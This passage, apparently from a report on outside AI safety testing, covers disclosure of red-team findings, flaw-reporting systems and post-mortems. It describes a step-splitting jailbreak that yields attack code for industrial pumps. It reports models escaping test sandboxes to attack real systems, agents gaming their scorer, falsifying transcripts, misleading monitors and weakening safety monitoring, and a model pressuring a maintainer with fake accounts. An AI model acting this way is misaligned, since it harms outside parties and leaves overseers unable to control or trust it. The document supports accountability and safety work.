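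Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, say that most leading developers already document their safety tests publicly, which lets outsiders examine their methods. The verification proposal would require a public statement of the evaluation's limits, overall result and weaknesses. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that companies should test models before and after adding safeguards and report both results. The first result shows what the model could do if the safeguards failed, and the second shows how well the safeguards work.

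Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an arrangement that can give the public two accounts to compare. Evaluators could publish independently, after the company's review and possible redactions, and the company wrote its own summary of their main findings.

Information can be lost between a finding and its fix. Suppose the developer with $600 million in revenue, which has signed the EU code, hires a firm to attack its new model. The firm finds that the model refuses to write software for sabotaging a water plant but complies if the attacker splits the request into small steps.

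| | Full report to the developer | Filing to the AI Office | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness | Eleven harmless-looking requests produce a working program for taking over a named make of pump controller | Splitting a request into steps can produce help with attacks on industrial equipment | "Some multi-step attacks reduced the effectiveness of our safeguards" |
| Success rate | 15 of 150 attempts with safeguards on; 90 of 150 with them off | 10% with safeguards on | Not stated |
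| Cost to an attacker | $3 per attempt, or $30 per success | "Low" | Not stated |
| Evidence | All 300 conversations | Two shortened examples | None |
| Severity | High, with reasons | High | Not stated |
| Repair | Three recommendations | New filter added | "We have since strengthened our safeguards" |
| Retest | Recommended | Planned | Not mentioned |

The AI Office learns that the problem is serious but cannot reproduce the attack without asking for more evidence. It also does not learn that the success rate rises to 60% without safeguards, which means the model has the dangerous ability and only the safeguards hold it back. Because the filing leaves out the number of attempts, the AI Office cannot calculate that the true success rate for this attack is probably between about 6% and 16%.

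The public loses much more because the system card, though entirely true, doesn't let a reader tell this finding from a trivial one or learn that nobody has retested the repair. A bank deciding whether to build a chatbot on the model may have no other information. The developer could have written: "With safeguards on, an outside firm obtained working attack code for industrial equipment in 15 of 150 attempts. We rated this as high severity and added a filter, which the firm has not yet retested." This would tell customers what they need to know and give an attacker very little help.

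### What a company can fairly leave out

The best reason for withholding a detail is that criminals could use it. The developer can leave the eleven requests and the make of controller out of the system card. It may have to keep them out even after the repair, because the same requests might work on other companies' models. The success rate and severity do not help anyone carry out the attack.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over evaluators' publications for this reason. A filter's design can be a trade secret, but competitors cannot learn how to build one from the fact that it failed in 15 of 150 attempts. Disclosure is harder when the measurement itself is commercially valuable, as with METR's evidence about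 how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The company can then show the evidence to a regulator or a second evaluator, who can check the conclusion.

A published failure can also help people who sue the company. That legal risk can justify removing lawyers' advice, but not hiding a dangerous failure, since the people who might sue are often the ones who need the warning. A company can limit the risk by asking testers to describe what they observed and leave questions of liability to its lawyers. Privacy law may also require the company to remove customers' personal details.

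Embarrassment is not a good reason to remove anything from a report, but a developer that wants to hide an embarrassing result can often give a security or commercial reason instead. One way to check that reason is to ask whether the developer would have removed the same detail from a good result. If it would have published that 0 of 150 attempts succeeded, it has no security or commercial reason to hide that 15 of 150 did.

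### From the report to a closed finding

Each finding needs a named person with the authority and budget to deal with it. If it is assigned to "the safety team", everyone on the team can assume that somebody else is handling it. For embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend making a senior employee formally accountable for the company's response.

The owner also needs a deadline that reflects the finding's severity and how many people can access the system. If the model in the example is public, the developer might allow two days for a temporary measure, such as blocking questions about pump controllers, and 30 days for a lasting repair. If it is unreleased, the developer can make the repair a condition of release.

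Some fixes have little to do with the model. At a workshop in October 2024, Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon University estimated that secure software development would have prevented about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). A deployer usually cannot retrain the model, but it has other options. The bank could add a filter, remove the chatbot's access to customer records, or switch to another developer's model.

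The company may instead decide to accept the risk. This can be reasonable, for example if the only available filter would also stop water engineers from getting help with their work. Someone senior should then sign a statement that gives the reasons, the remaining risk and an expiry date, because a temporary exception could otherwise last as long as the product. The signer should not be the manager responsible for launching the product on time.

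If the client fixes a flaw, the firm that found it should test the fix, because it has the logs and knows which details made the attack work. The first contract should include the price of this retest so that the client does not save money by skipping it.

Repeating the original attack is only the first part of a retest. Suppose the new filter stops all 150 attempts, which suggests that the attack now succeeds less than about 2% of the time. The firm then splits the request into different steps and succeeds in 9 of 150 attempts, or 6%. The filter blocks one version of the attack, but the weakness remains, so the finding should stay open. A developer that repeated only the original attack would have closed it. The firm should also send ordinary questions about pumps, since a filter that blocked all of them would pass the security test but make the model useless to engineers.

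The closure record lists the change, the version that contains it, the retest results, the remaining risk, the person who approved the decision and everyone the company has told. It should use separate labels for "fixed" and "risk accepted", because "closed" could mean either. The company should then rerun the attack on each new version.

Outsiders seldom see such records. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to report publicly at least once a quarter and list the recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. The developer would publish which recommendations it will adopt and how, and then report its progress. These measures would make it much harder for a company to promise a fix in a system card and then neglect it.

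### Telling the other companies affected

The attack in the example might also work on other developers' models, but the company that paid for the test has little commercial reason to warn its competitors. For ordinary software, security researchers have a custom called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder first tells the software's maker, gives it time to fix the problem, and only then tells the public.

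Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed a similar process for AI in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. Coordinated flaw disclosure covers more than security holes, because an AI system can also do harm by giving biased or dangerous answers to ordinary users. The proposal, which Ghosh presented at the 2024 workshop, included fuller documentation of each model, automated checks of reported flaws, a process for settling disputes, and a scope that changes as people find new uses for a system. Disputes are likely because a company may say it intended the behaviour that a researcher reports.

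At the same workshop, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that penetration testers have rules about whom to tell and when, whereas people who find flaws in AI have to improvise. If thousands of companies build products on a flawed model, it is unclear whether the finder should tell only the developer or those companies too.

In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed a fuller system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Testers would write standard flaw reports and follow agreed rules. AI companies would run disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs and protect good-faith testers from legal action. A shared centre would then send each report to everyone affected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) explains how such a centre could use tags to direct reports. Meta might subscribe to reports tagged with the name of its model Llama 3.3, while a government agency might subscribe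 to all reports tagged as a cybersecurity risk. The agency would hear about the pump attack regardless of which developer's model had failed.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turned part of this proposal into a working system. They first compared 12 existing ways to report AI flaws and incidents, and found that a conscientious tester might have to fill in several very different forms, one of which had 53 fields and another seven. Most asked for the model's name but not for details developers need to reproduce the problem, such as the model's version and whether the tester reached it through a website or another company's product. Only three let people report anonymously, and only two asked whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, which affects how urgently the recipient must act.

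FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in all. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system directs them to the proper authorities, because even sending the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise it produces a report in a standard machine-readable format, which they can download or send to several developers, agencies and databases at once.

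Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had security researchers try early versions of FLARE-AI on real flaws. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Sharing a report with more recipients also increases the risk that an unfixed attack will leak. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports, but it cannot make recipients respond or control what they do with the reports.

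A paid firm also needs its client's permission to warn other affected companies. The contract could allow these warnings after a fixed period, as long as they don't name the client or describe its product. Clients have a reason to agree, because they may one day depend on a warning from another company's tester.

### What developers say outside tests are for

The Frontier Model Forum is an association of leading AI developers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its members use outside assessors, or are considering using them, for three purposes:

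- **Confirmation.** Assessors check the developer's own work. They may repeat its tests, ask whether those tests measure the right thing, or examine the argument that leads from the results to a claim of safety.
- **Robustness.** Assessors apply methods of their own. This includes red teaming.
- **Supplementation.** Assessors provide skills or staff that the developer lacks, such as biologists who can judge whether an answer would really help someone make a weapon.

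The purpose of outside testing affects what should happen to a bad result. If an assessor repeats a test and gets a different answer, the developer has to defend or withdraw its claim. If a biologist finds a problem while working as an extra member of the developer's team, the developer can treat it as an internal matter, and nobody outside may hear of it. Readers can't tell which kind of testing took place if the developer writes only that "outside experts took part" in the system card.

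The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges the limits of these methods. Repeating a developer's tests makes most sense when a result is surprising or just below a danger threshold, but it takes time and computing power, and the developer may be unwilling to share everything the assessor needs. A reviewer who reads only documents learns how safeguards are supposed to work but may miss how they work in practice. Few organisations can do rigorous assessments, and their results are hard to compare without technical standards.

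The forum wants assessors to make recommendations that developers can act on, but says outside assessments complement, and do not replace, internal safety processes. It lists protocols for sharing findings as future work. The forum describes practices that members use or have considered and sets no standards, so its account cannot show how often members change a model because an outsider found a problem.

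### How often companies respond in public

Harvard's Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* on 18 November 2026. For the paper, Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations on leading AI models, then looked for public responses to the findings.

| What they counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
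| Reports, March 2023 to August 2026 | 449 | |
| Distinct findings in those reports | 1,120 | |
| Adverse findings | 211 | 19% of all findings |
| Adverse findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 | 85% of adverse findings |
| Significant findings without a qualifying company response | 154 | 86% of significant findings |
| Adverse findings with documented uptake in policy | 40 | 19% of adverse findings |
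| Adverse findings that led to binding policy action | 1 | 0.5% of adverse findings |

The coding rules explain much of the headline figure. An adverse finding had to rest on evidence, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that could be a credible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks, so companies cannot easily dismiss these findings as an outsider's idea of danger. The researchers set the criteria for significant risk in advance.

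To count as a response, a measure had to be specific and proportionate to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the measure publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. A general promise to improve safety would not count, nor would a new filter that the company announced without mentioning the finding. For example, Anthropic's 24-hour repair of a monitoring bug that METR found would count only if Anthropic had also documented the repair publicly and attributed it to METR's finding.

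Some of the 154 findings may therefore have led to repairs that nobody announced. Companies may keep quiet because announcing a repair can draw attention to a weakness in older versions or look like an admission of fault. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, also relied on public documents, and its authors think they probably underestimated what companies do. They also warn against overestimating it, because a company that acknowledges a risk has not necessarily done anything about it.

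Companies responded publicly to 25 of the 179 significant findings in the Belfer Center figures, but they may have fixed others without saying so. If they silently fixed 65 of the other 154 (42%), they dealt with about half of the total, while 136 silent fixes (88%) would mean they dealt with nine in ten. The figures are compatible with either. Even the 25 public responses may include repairs that did not work.

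Other evidence is mixed. Anthropic repaired that bug quickly, but in the cases Feffer and colleagues reviewed, most of the weaknesses published by uninvited researchers persisted. OpenAI's public reply to the gpt-oss reviewers shows that a developer can acknowledge outside findings without obvious harm.

Researchers could test the objection by repeating the original attacks. By retesting a random sample of 40 of the 154 findings, they could estimate the share that still worked to within about 15 percentage points. Some of the older models are probably no longer available, though, and an attack may fail on a newer model for reasons unrelated to the original finding. *Unmitigated?* suggests surveys or interviews to uncover measures that companies have not published, and incident reports or enforcement records as an outside check.

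For now, the study is strong evidence that companies rarely show the public how they responded, but much weaker evidence that they did nothing. The lack of public information is still a serious problem, because a bank choosing a model cannot tell whether a flaw was fixed quietly or not at all, and an evaluator who hears nothing does not know whether to keep warning people.

The study also covers only published reports, which leaves out most of what paid firms write for their clients. Clients might respond more often to findings they paid for, or they might ignore them more easily because nobody else can see them. Casper co-wrote the paper by Charnock and colleagues that calls for formal follow-up, and so already favoured that remedy. This does not make the count wrong, but it could have influenced it, because coders have to judge whether a response was proportionate.

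Governments took one binding action in three and a half years, which may reflect a lack of suitable laws as much as a lack of interest. For most of the period, few governments had binding powers over AI models. The European Commission gained its power to fine developers only in August 2026, the month the period ended.

### Inspectors in other industries

The Belfer Center study compares outside evaluators of AI with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, modelled on those sectors, could make AI companies respond more consistently.

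Charnock and colleagues give examples of the access inspectors have in some of these sectors. An American slaughterhouse cannot process animals for human food unless a federal inspector is continuously present. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and the OCC has staff permanently on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

METR has six people in Anthropic's offices, more than the minimum number of inspectors at a nuclear plant. But Anthropic could end this voluntary arrangement and keep training models, whereas a slaughterhouse has to stop work if its inspector leaves. At the 2024 workshop, Deborah Raji, a researcher who has worked as an auditor, similarly complained that companies under audit face little accountability.

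Giving AI evaluators these powers would be difficult because they often disagree about whether a model has failed at all, whereas a meat inspector can usually apply settled rules about what is fit to eat. An evaluator who could stop a release without an agreed standard for doing so could make arbitrary decisions that a company would have good reason to resist. It would be easier to require the company to say by a fixed date whether it accepts a finding and what it will do, and then to let the original tester check the repair.

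A large developer could promise, in its published framework, to respond publicly within 60 days to every serious outside finding about catastrophic risk. None of the three state laws on frontier models requires such a response, but California's attorney general could sue a developer that made this promise and then stayed silent.

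## Writing and reading a post-mortem

A retest can show that a company has repaired one weakness, but the company needs a post-mortem to learn why nobody noticed it sooner. A post-mortem is a written account of what happened, why it happened, and what will change. It is separate from the incident reports that some laws require, which are often due before anyone understands the causes.

AI companies took the post-mortem from software operations, where engineers write one after a serious outage. In 2012 John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, popularised a "blameless" version in which engineers can describe their own mistakes without fear of punishment. Accident investigators had the idea earlier. Under international civil aviation rules, they try to prevent the next accident and do not assign blame or liability. US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports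 out of lawsuits for damages.

### What a post-mortem contains

After an exercise, the client and the testers mainly want to know what the red team missed. They can compare its findings with customers' complaints and with flaws that others have reported in the same model. If two teams tested the system separately, the overlap between their findings also gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses remain. Suppose team A found 12 weaknesses in the bank's chatbot, team B found 10, and six were the same. Team B found half of the weaknesses team A found, so it may have found about half of the total, which suggests a total of about 20. Together the teams found 16, leaving about four. If only two had been the same, the estimated total would be 60, with 40 still to find. The true number is probably higher in both cases, because weaknesses that are easy to find turn up in both teams' lists and inflate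 the overlap.

A post-mortem has more to cover after an incident. The table below uses a hypothetical failure at the bank, whose red team had tested the chatbot in November 2026.

| Part | What it should contain | The bank's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Dated events, from the change that made the failure possible to the repair | 8 February 2027: the bank connects the chatbot to a new search tool. 1 March, 09:40: a customer complains. 11:15: the bank disconnects the tool |
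| Impact | Who suffered what harm, and how the company knows | The logs show that the chatbot revealed 23 customers' addresses |
| Detection | Who noticed, how, and after how long | A customer, after 21 days; no alarm went off |
| Causes | Technical and organisational causes, with evidence | The tool returned whole customer records, and nobody had to approve the change |
| Why earlier tests missed it | The difference between what the testers covered and what failed | The red team tested a version without the tool, and the contract did not require a retest |
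| Actions | Each with an owner, a date and a way to check it | The head of digital banking will require a retest after every change of tool from 15 March; the red team will attack the repaired chatbot by 31 March |
| Unknowns | What the company could not establish, and why | The bank keeps logs for 14 days, so it cannot count leaks before 15 February |

OpenAI published an early example of a post-mortem in May 2025, a few days after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model had flattered users and endorsed their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said that its automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It suspected that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down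 ratings, had contributed. It promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could block future releases. The post-mortem showed that OpenAI had given good test results more weight than the testers' judgement, but it named no deadlines or people responsible for the promised changes, so readers could not easily check whether OpenAI had made them.

### Candour and blame

The engineer who connected the bank's search tool knows best why doing so seemed safe. If the bank dismisses people who admit such mistakes, the next engineer will say less, and the bank may never learn that a tight deadline left no time for a test. Dismissing the engineer also leaves the replacement with the same deadline.

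Aviation investigators can leave out blame because courts and regulators deal with liability separately. After an AI incident there may be no such process, and the company's post-mortem may be the only account. If it also leaves out blame, perhaps nobody will be held accountable. This particularly benefits senior managers, who set the budgets and launch dates.

The conflict is smaller if the post-mortem protects people who report honest mistakes but still names the company and the senior role responsible for each decision and fix. The bank's table names the head of digital banking, who can require retests, rather than the engineer. Someone who deliberately hid the leak would not deserve this protection.

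### How Anthropic's account changed

In 2026 Anthropic twice explained how Claude models had reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It began searching its records for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic started the search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. It had found three incidents by 24 July, notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

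Irregular, the security company that also evaluates OpenAI's models, had built all the tests involved. In each one, a model had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

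In September Anthropic published a much longer account that changed both the count and the explanation.

| | 30 July | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Records searched | 141,006 runs | About 481 million transcripts, with 9.2 million escalated for closer review |
| Incidents | Three, in six runs | Four, in seven runs |
| Earliest incident | April | January |
| Main explanation | Closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour | An operational failure that exposed biased reasoning and recklessness in the models |
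| The research model's decision to stop | A reason for cautious optimism | Possibly luck |
| METR's review | Under discussion | Agreement signed |

The July search relied on AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts (the full records of what a model wrote and did). Anthropic found them in August while collecting transcripts for METR. They included the January incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Preparing for an outside review therefore improved the account before METR published any findings.

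Anthropic then searched about 3,400 times as many records. Software flagged the 2% of transcripts that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding the four again is only weak evidence that the search catches everything, because a search that caught 70% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in four, and one that caught half would do so about one time in 16. Anthropic could learn more by hiding invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

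The changed explanation matters more than the extra incident. In July Anthropic wrote that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. Its evidence was largely what the models had written in their reasoning. In September Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

Anthropic tested the explanation by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly recognised such evidence only about 1% of the time. Anthropic also reran the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then said that the target might be real 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about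 45% of runs, much as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet reliably stopped the model from taking its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

These experiments support Anthropic's change of mind, but they are limited because other AI models graded many of the answers and an edited transcript differs from the original situation. Anthropic also reran the research model from the point where it had stopped its attack. The model stopped again in only about 5.5% of reruns, so the single run described in July was less reassuring than that account suggested.

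A company needs to know why a model acted harmfully before it can choose the right repair. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* makes this case for what it calls model forensics. It explains that a harmful action does not by itself prove that a model is misaligned, and that a simple filter will not stop a model that intends to get around it. If the Claude models had only been confused, closing the internet connection and writing clearer instructions might have been enough. Biased reasoning also calls for changes to training and monitoring. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not, because the model's claim that everything was simulated had misled the monitor too.

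The first explanation of an incident can be hard to replace. In *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Stan (2026) summarised the September account by writing that the environment had "lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it", which is close to the explanation Anthropic had just qualified.

Anthropic also explained that its tests before release had given no warning because they had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It found no single root cause in training, but it disclosed a decision that it now considers a mistake. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it could not finish a task legitimately, and it released the other. The released version had scored slightly worse on alignment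 tests, within the normal variation, but employees found it much more usable.

Anthropic deserves credit for this admission, since no outsider could have known about the decision. The admission is also a good example of what a blameless account leaves out. Anthropic promised not to accept such a compromise in more powerful models but did not give the job title of whoever made the decision or could veto the next one.

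The repairs are in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which the company published on 31 August. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added software that blocks a model's attempts to escape and alerts a person. It has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to:

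- seal the test environment by default, and check this before each evaluation
- confirm that the model can solve the task
- tell the model which systems it may attack, as an instruction ("do not use the internet") and not as a claim ("you have no internet access")
- monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

Anthropic tested newer models in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The lower rates suggest progress, but the test cannot show how the newer models would behave on the real internet, because they took such actions only when they said, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

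### What the testing partner published

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, concentrates on the fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Irregular attributed this to "human oversight", saying that its usual background check had missed the real company's web address. It said it had disabled the test, reviewed the logs and ensured that the affected parties were notified. It also explained, plausibly, that nobody had noticed the failures because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps, and the logs were already full of attacks that the models were supposed to carry out.

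Irregular did not give a total number of incidents, and readers cannot work one out from an upper limit on the rate because they do not know how many simulations Irregular ran. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed that their models attacked outside systems during Irregular's tests. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objected that Irregular gave no dates, no named owners for the repairs and no way to check them. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* noted that the post was unsigned and gave few details of the repairs.

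Most of this criticism seems fair, except The Record's suggestion that Irregular contradicted itself by calling manual review insufficient while promising more of it. Irregular had written that manual review was insufficient "though still necessary", which is consistent with promising more.

The two companies' accounts are more useful together than separately. Irregular traced the issue to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic wrote that each of its three July incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular may have meant only the incident with the company name, but if so, it left the other two largely unexplained. Irregular also wrote that the instructions gave the model the internal addresses where it would find its target, while Anthropic wrote that the instructions set no limits on where the model could look. Both statements may be true, because the instructions could have listed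 those addresses without forbidding the model to look elsewhere.

Neither company said publicly which of them was responsible for checking that the internet connection was closed. Anthropic described a misunderstanding between the two companies and wrote that, in line with a blameless culture, it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. This is generous to Irregular and gives Anthropic a reason to fix everything it can, but it does not help the next developer and tester decide who should check what. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, lists Irregular as the deployer in the incident with the malicious package, but that does not establish who was supposed to check the connection. A contract could settle this by naming the company that tests the connection before each run and the one that watches the logs.

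### What METR could see

Public information often isn't enough to explain an incident. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), incident reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out sensitive evidence such as an agent's reasoning or browser history. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, including the models' apparent "motives".

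Anthropic's agreement with METR goes some way towards this. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the four incidents, which gives it a chance to find others. It may also talk to employees, who have permission to share confidential information. In July, Anthropic had said that METR would be able to query the relevant models, which METR and Redwood Research could not do when they investigated the Hugging Face incident. The agreement covers eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

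In late November, METR's *Updates* listed no findings from this review. The list also omitted METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, so METR may have published findings that do not appear there. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) could be mistaken for the missing report, but it assesses a different Anthropic document, which was the only material the reviewers could access. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, but it removed nothing.

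The Hugging Face investigation gives a better idea of what outsiders can contribute. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how to fool the software that scored their test. Many also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained disguised actions, all on a small scale. An investigator therefore needs at least one set of logs that the agents cannot change.

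The investigators also needed to question the evidence OpenAI chose to give them. According to METR (2026), they used their first extra visit to ask how OpenAI had put the data together. On the second, they received a more comprehensive set of transcripts because their draft had pointed out that the earlier set was incomplete.

METR and Redwood mostly examined one week in July, and did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covered the incident more broadly, and the company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check key findings. Both reports came out on 26 August, and Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. METR and Redwood had not seen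 OpenAI's report beforehand, so their findings do not confirm what OpenAI wrote about its repairs.

### When the tester and the developer both investigate

In a separate incident in July, during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The AI Incident Database attributes 17 events to Mythos 5 and records no resulting harm. This time the tester had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfigured connection was not to blame. In its first report, in August, the institute named the models, gave the number of incidents and the times when staff detected them, and promised an independent review. The Record contrasted this report with Irregular's.

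The institute and Anthropic each investigated and published their results in October. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. Anthropic called its conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". This agreement carries some weight because the institute had set up the test and Anthropic had trained the model, so each would look better if the fault lay with the other's work.

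Anthropic and the institute disagreed about why newer Claude models behaved better. The possible reasons are improved training, which Anthropic had already credited for the decline in biased reasoning, and the models' awareness of being tested. The institute found that the newer models attacked less but also said more often that they were in a test. If awareness is the main reason, the improvement could disappear in real use. They could investigate this by comparing only runs in which the models showed no sign of suspicion, although a model may suspect a test without saying so.

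The investigations also had different results when they tested clear instructions. In the institute's replays of its scenario, Mythos 5 attacked no less often when it was told that its target was a real, unrelated person. In Anthropic's experiment with the malicious package, a plain statement that the system was real stopped the original attack. The scenarios and wording differed, so the results don't contradict each other. But a tester who had read only Anthropic's account might rely too heavily on a well-written warning.

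OpenAI has published accounts of its agents' incidents as a series. By 16 October it had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaviour, most from May or June, according to Fortune. On 20 October, ABC News reported two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, an admission that is more useful than a confident guess.

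Outsiders can look for patterns across a series of post-mortems that they would miss in a single one. But OpenAI selects the cases, and the number 19 means little unless readers know how many runs the company searched and how. Publication may also come too late for the people affected. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age.

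### Judging a post-mortem

A reader can start by asking who wrote the account and which explanation would suit them. A developer may prefer to blame a partner's misconfiguration, and a tester an unpredictable model. Statements that hurt the author, such as Anthropic's admission about how it trained Mythos 5, deserve more trust, and unsigned accounts deserve less.

It also matters who could contradict the author, because that person needs access to the same evidence and the freedom to publish. Victims know what happened to their own systems but rarely see the model's transcripts. A partner has the logs but may be reluctant to contradict a customer. An outside reviewer such as METR, which takes no payment from the companies for such work, is in a stronger position if the company cannot veto the report.

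To judge whether the search was complete, readers need to know which records the company searched, how it searched them and which ones it no longer had. "We found three incidents" could mean that there were only three or that the company stopped looking after three. A good account estimates how many incidents the search missed.

Finally, the reader should check whether anyone has verified the fixes. A test in which the new monitor catches the original failure is stronger evidence than a promise to improve monitoring, and a full retest by an outsider is stronger still.

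The answers can differ from one part of an account to another. In the bank's case, the red team will test the repair, so by April readers should have good reason to believe that the leak has stopped. They should be more sceptical about the count of 23 addresses, because the chatbot could leak for 21 days and the logs cover only the last 14. If it leaked at a steady rate, the true number is about 35, and the bank should warn every customer whose record the search tool could reach.

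## Finding the pressures on a tester's independence

When a red team reports that a chatbot resisted almost every attack, the client cannot tell from the result alone whether the chatbot is strong or the testers went easy on it. Testers can do this without writing anything false, for example by dropping a promising lead, and they may not notice they are doing it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* points out that conflicts of interest can affect what even well-meaning experts notice and how they present it. Forensic scientists had to develop safeguards for this reason.

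The main pressures do not all push in the same direction.

| Pressure | Likely effect on the report | What to ask the tester |
|---|---|---|
| The client chooses and pays | Milder | Who picked the tester, from how many candidates? |
| Future contracts or access depend on goodwill | Milder | What share of its income or data comes from this company? |
| Staff move between tester and developer | Milder, or blind to the same risks | Who on the team has worked for the company, holds its shares or has applied for a job there? |
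| Investors or donors hold stakes in AI companies | Depends on whose model is under test | Who funds or owns the tester, and with how much? |
| The tester also sells protective products | More alarming, especially about problems its products fix | How many past clients went on to buy them? |
| A security vendor or AI developer buys the tester | Closer to the buyer's interests | Who sets its priorities now, and who can see the results? |

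### Choosing and paying the tester

In most commercial red teaming, the company whose system is being tested picks and pays the testers. The same paper compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that did not get the top rating for a package of securities from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, and many securities backed by risky mortgages got the top one.

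A client that shops around for a tester can distort the results even if every tester is honest. Suppose five firms would test the same chatbot in good faith and find 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 serious weaknesses, because they differ in skill and effort. If the client can guess which firm would find the fewest and hires it, the report will be honest but will list only two weaknesses.

How much this matters depends on why the client wants the report. A bank would suffer much of the harm from a leaking chatbot, so it has good reason to hire the toughest firm it can afford if it only wants to find the leaks. If it wants something to show a regulator or its customers, it may prefer the gentlest firm.

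### What a harsh report can cost the tester

Suppose a firm has a $400,000 contract for one year, which the client can renew up to four times. After a mild report, the client has a 90% chance of renewing each year. After a harsh one, the chance falls to 60%. The firm gets the second renewal only if it got the first, so the expected number of renewals is:

- after a mild report: 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ ≈ 3.10
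- after a harsh report: 0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + 0.6⁴ ≈ 1.31

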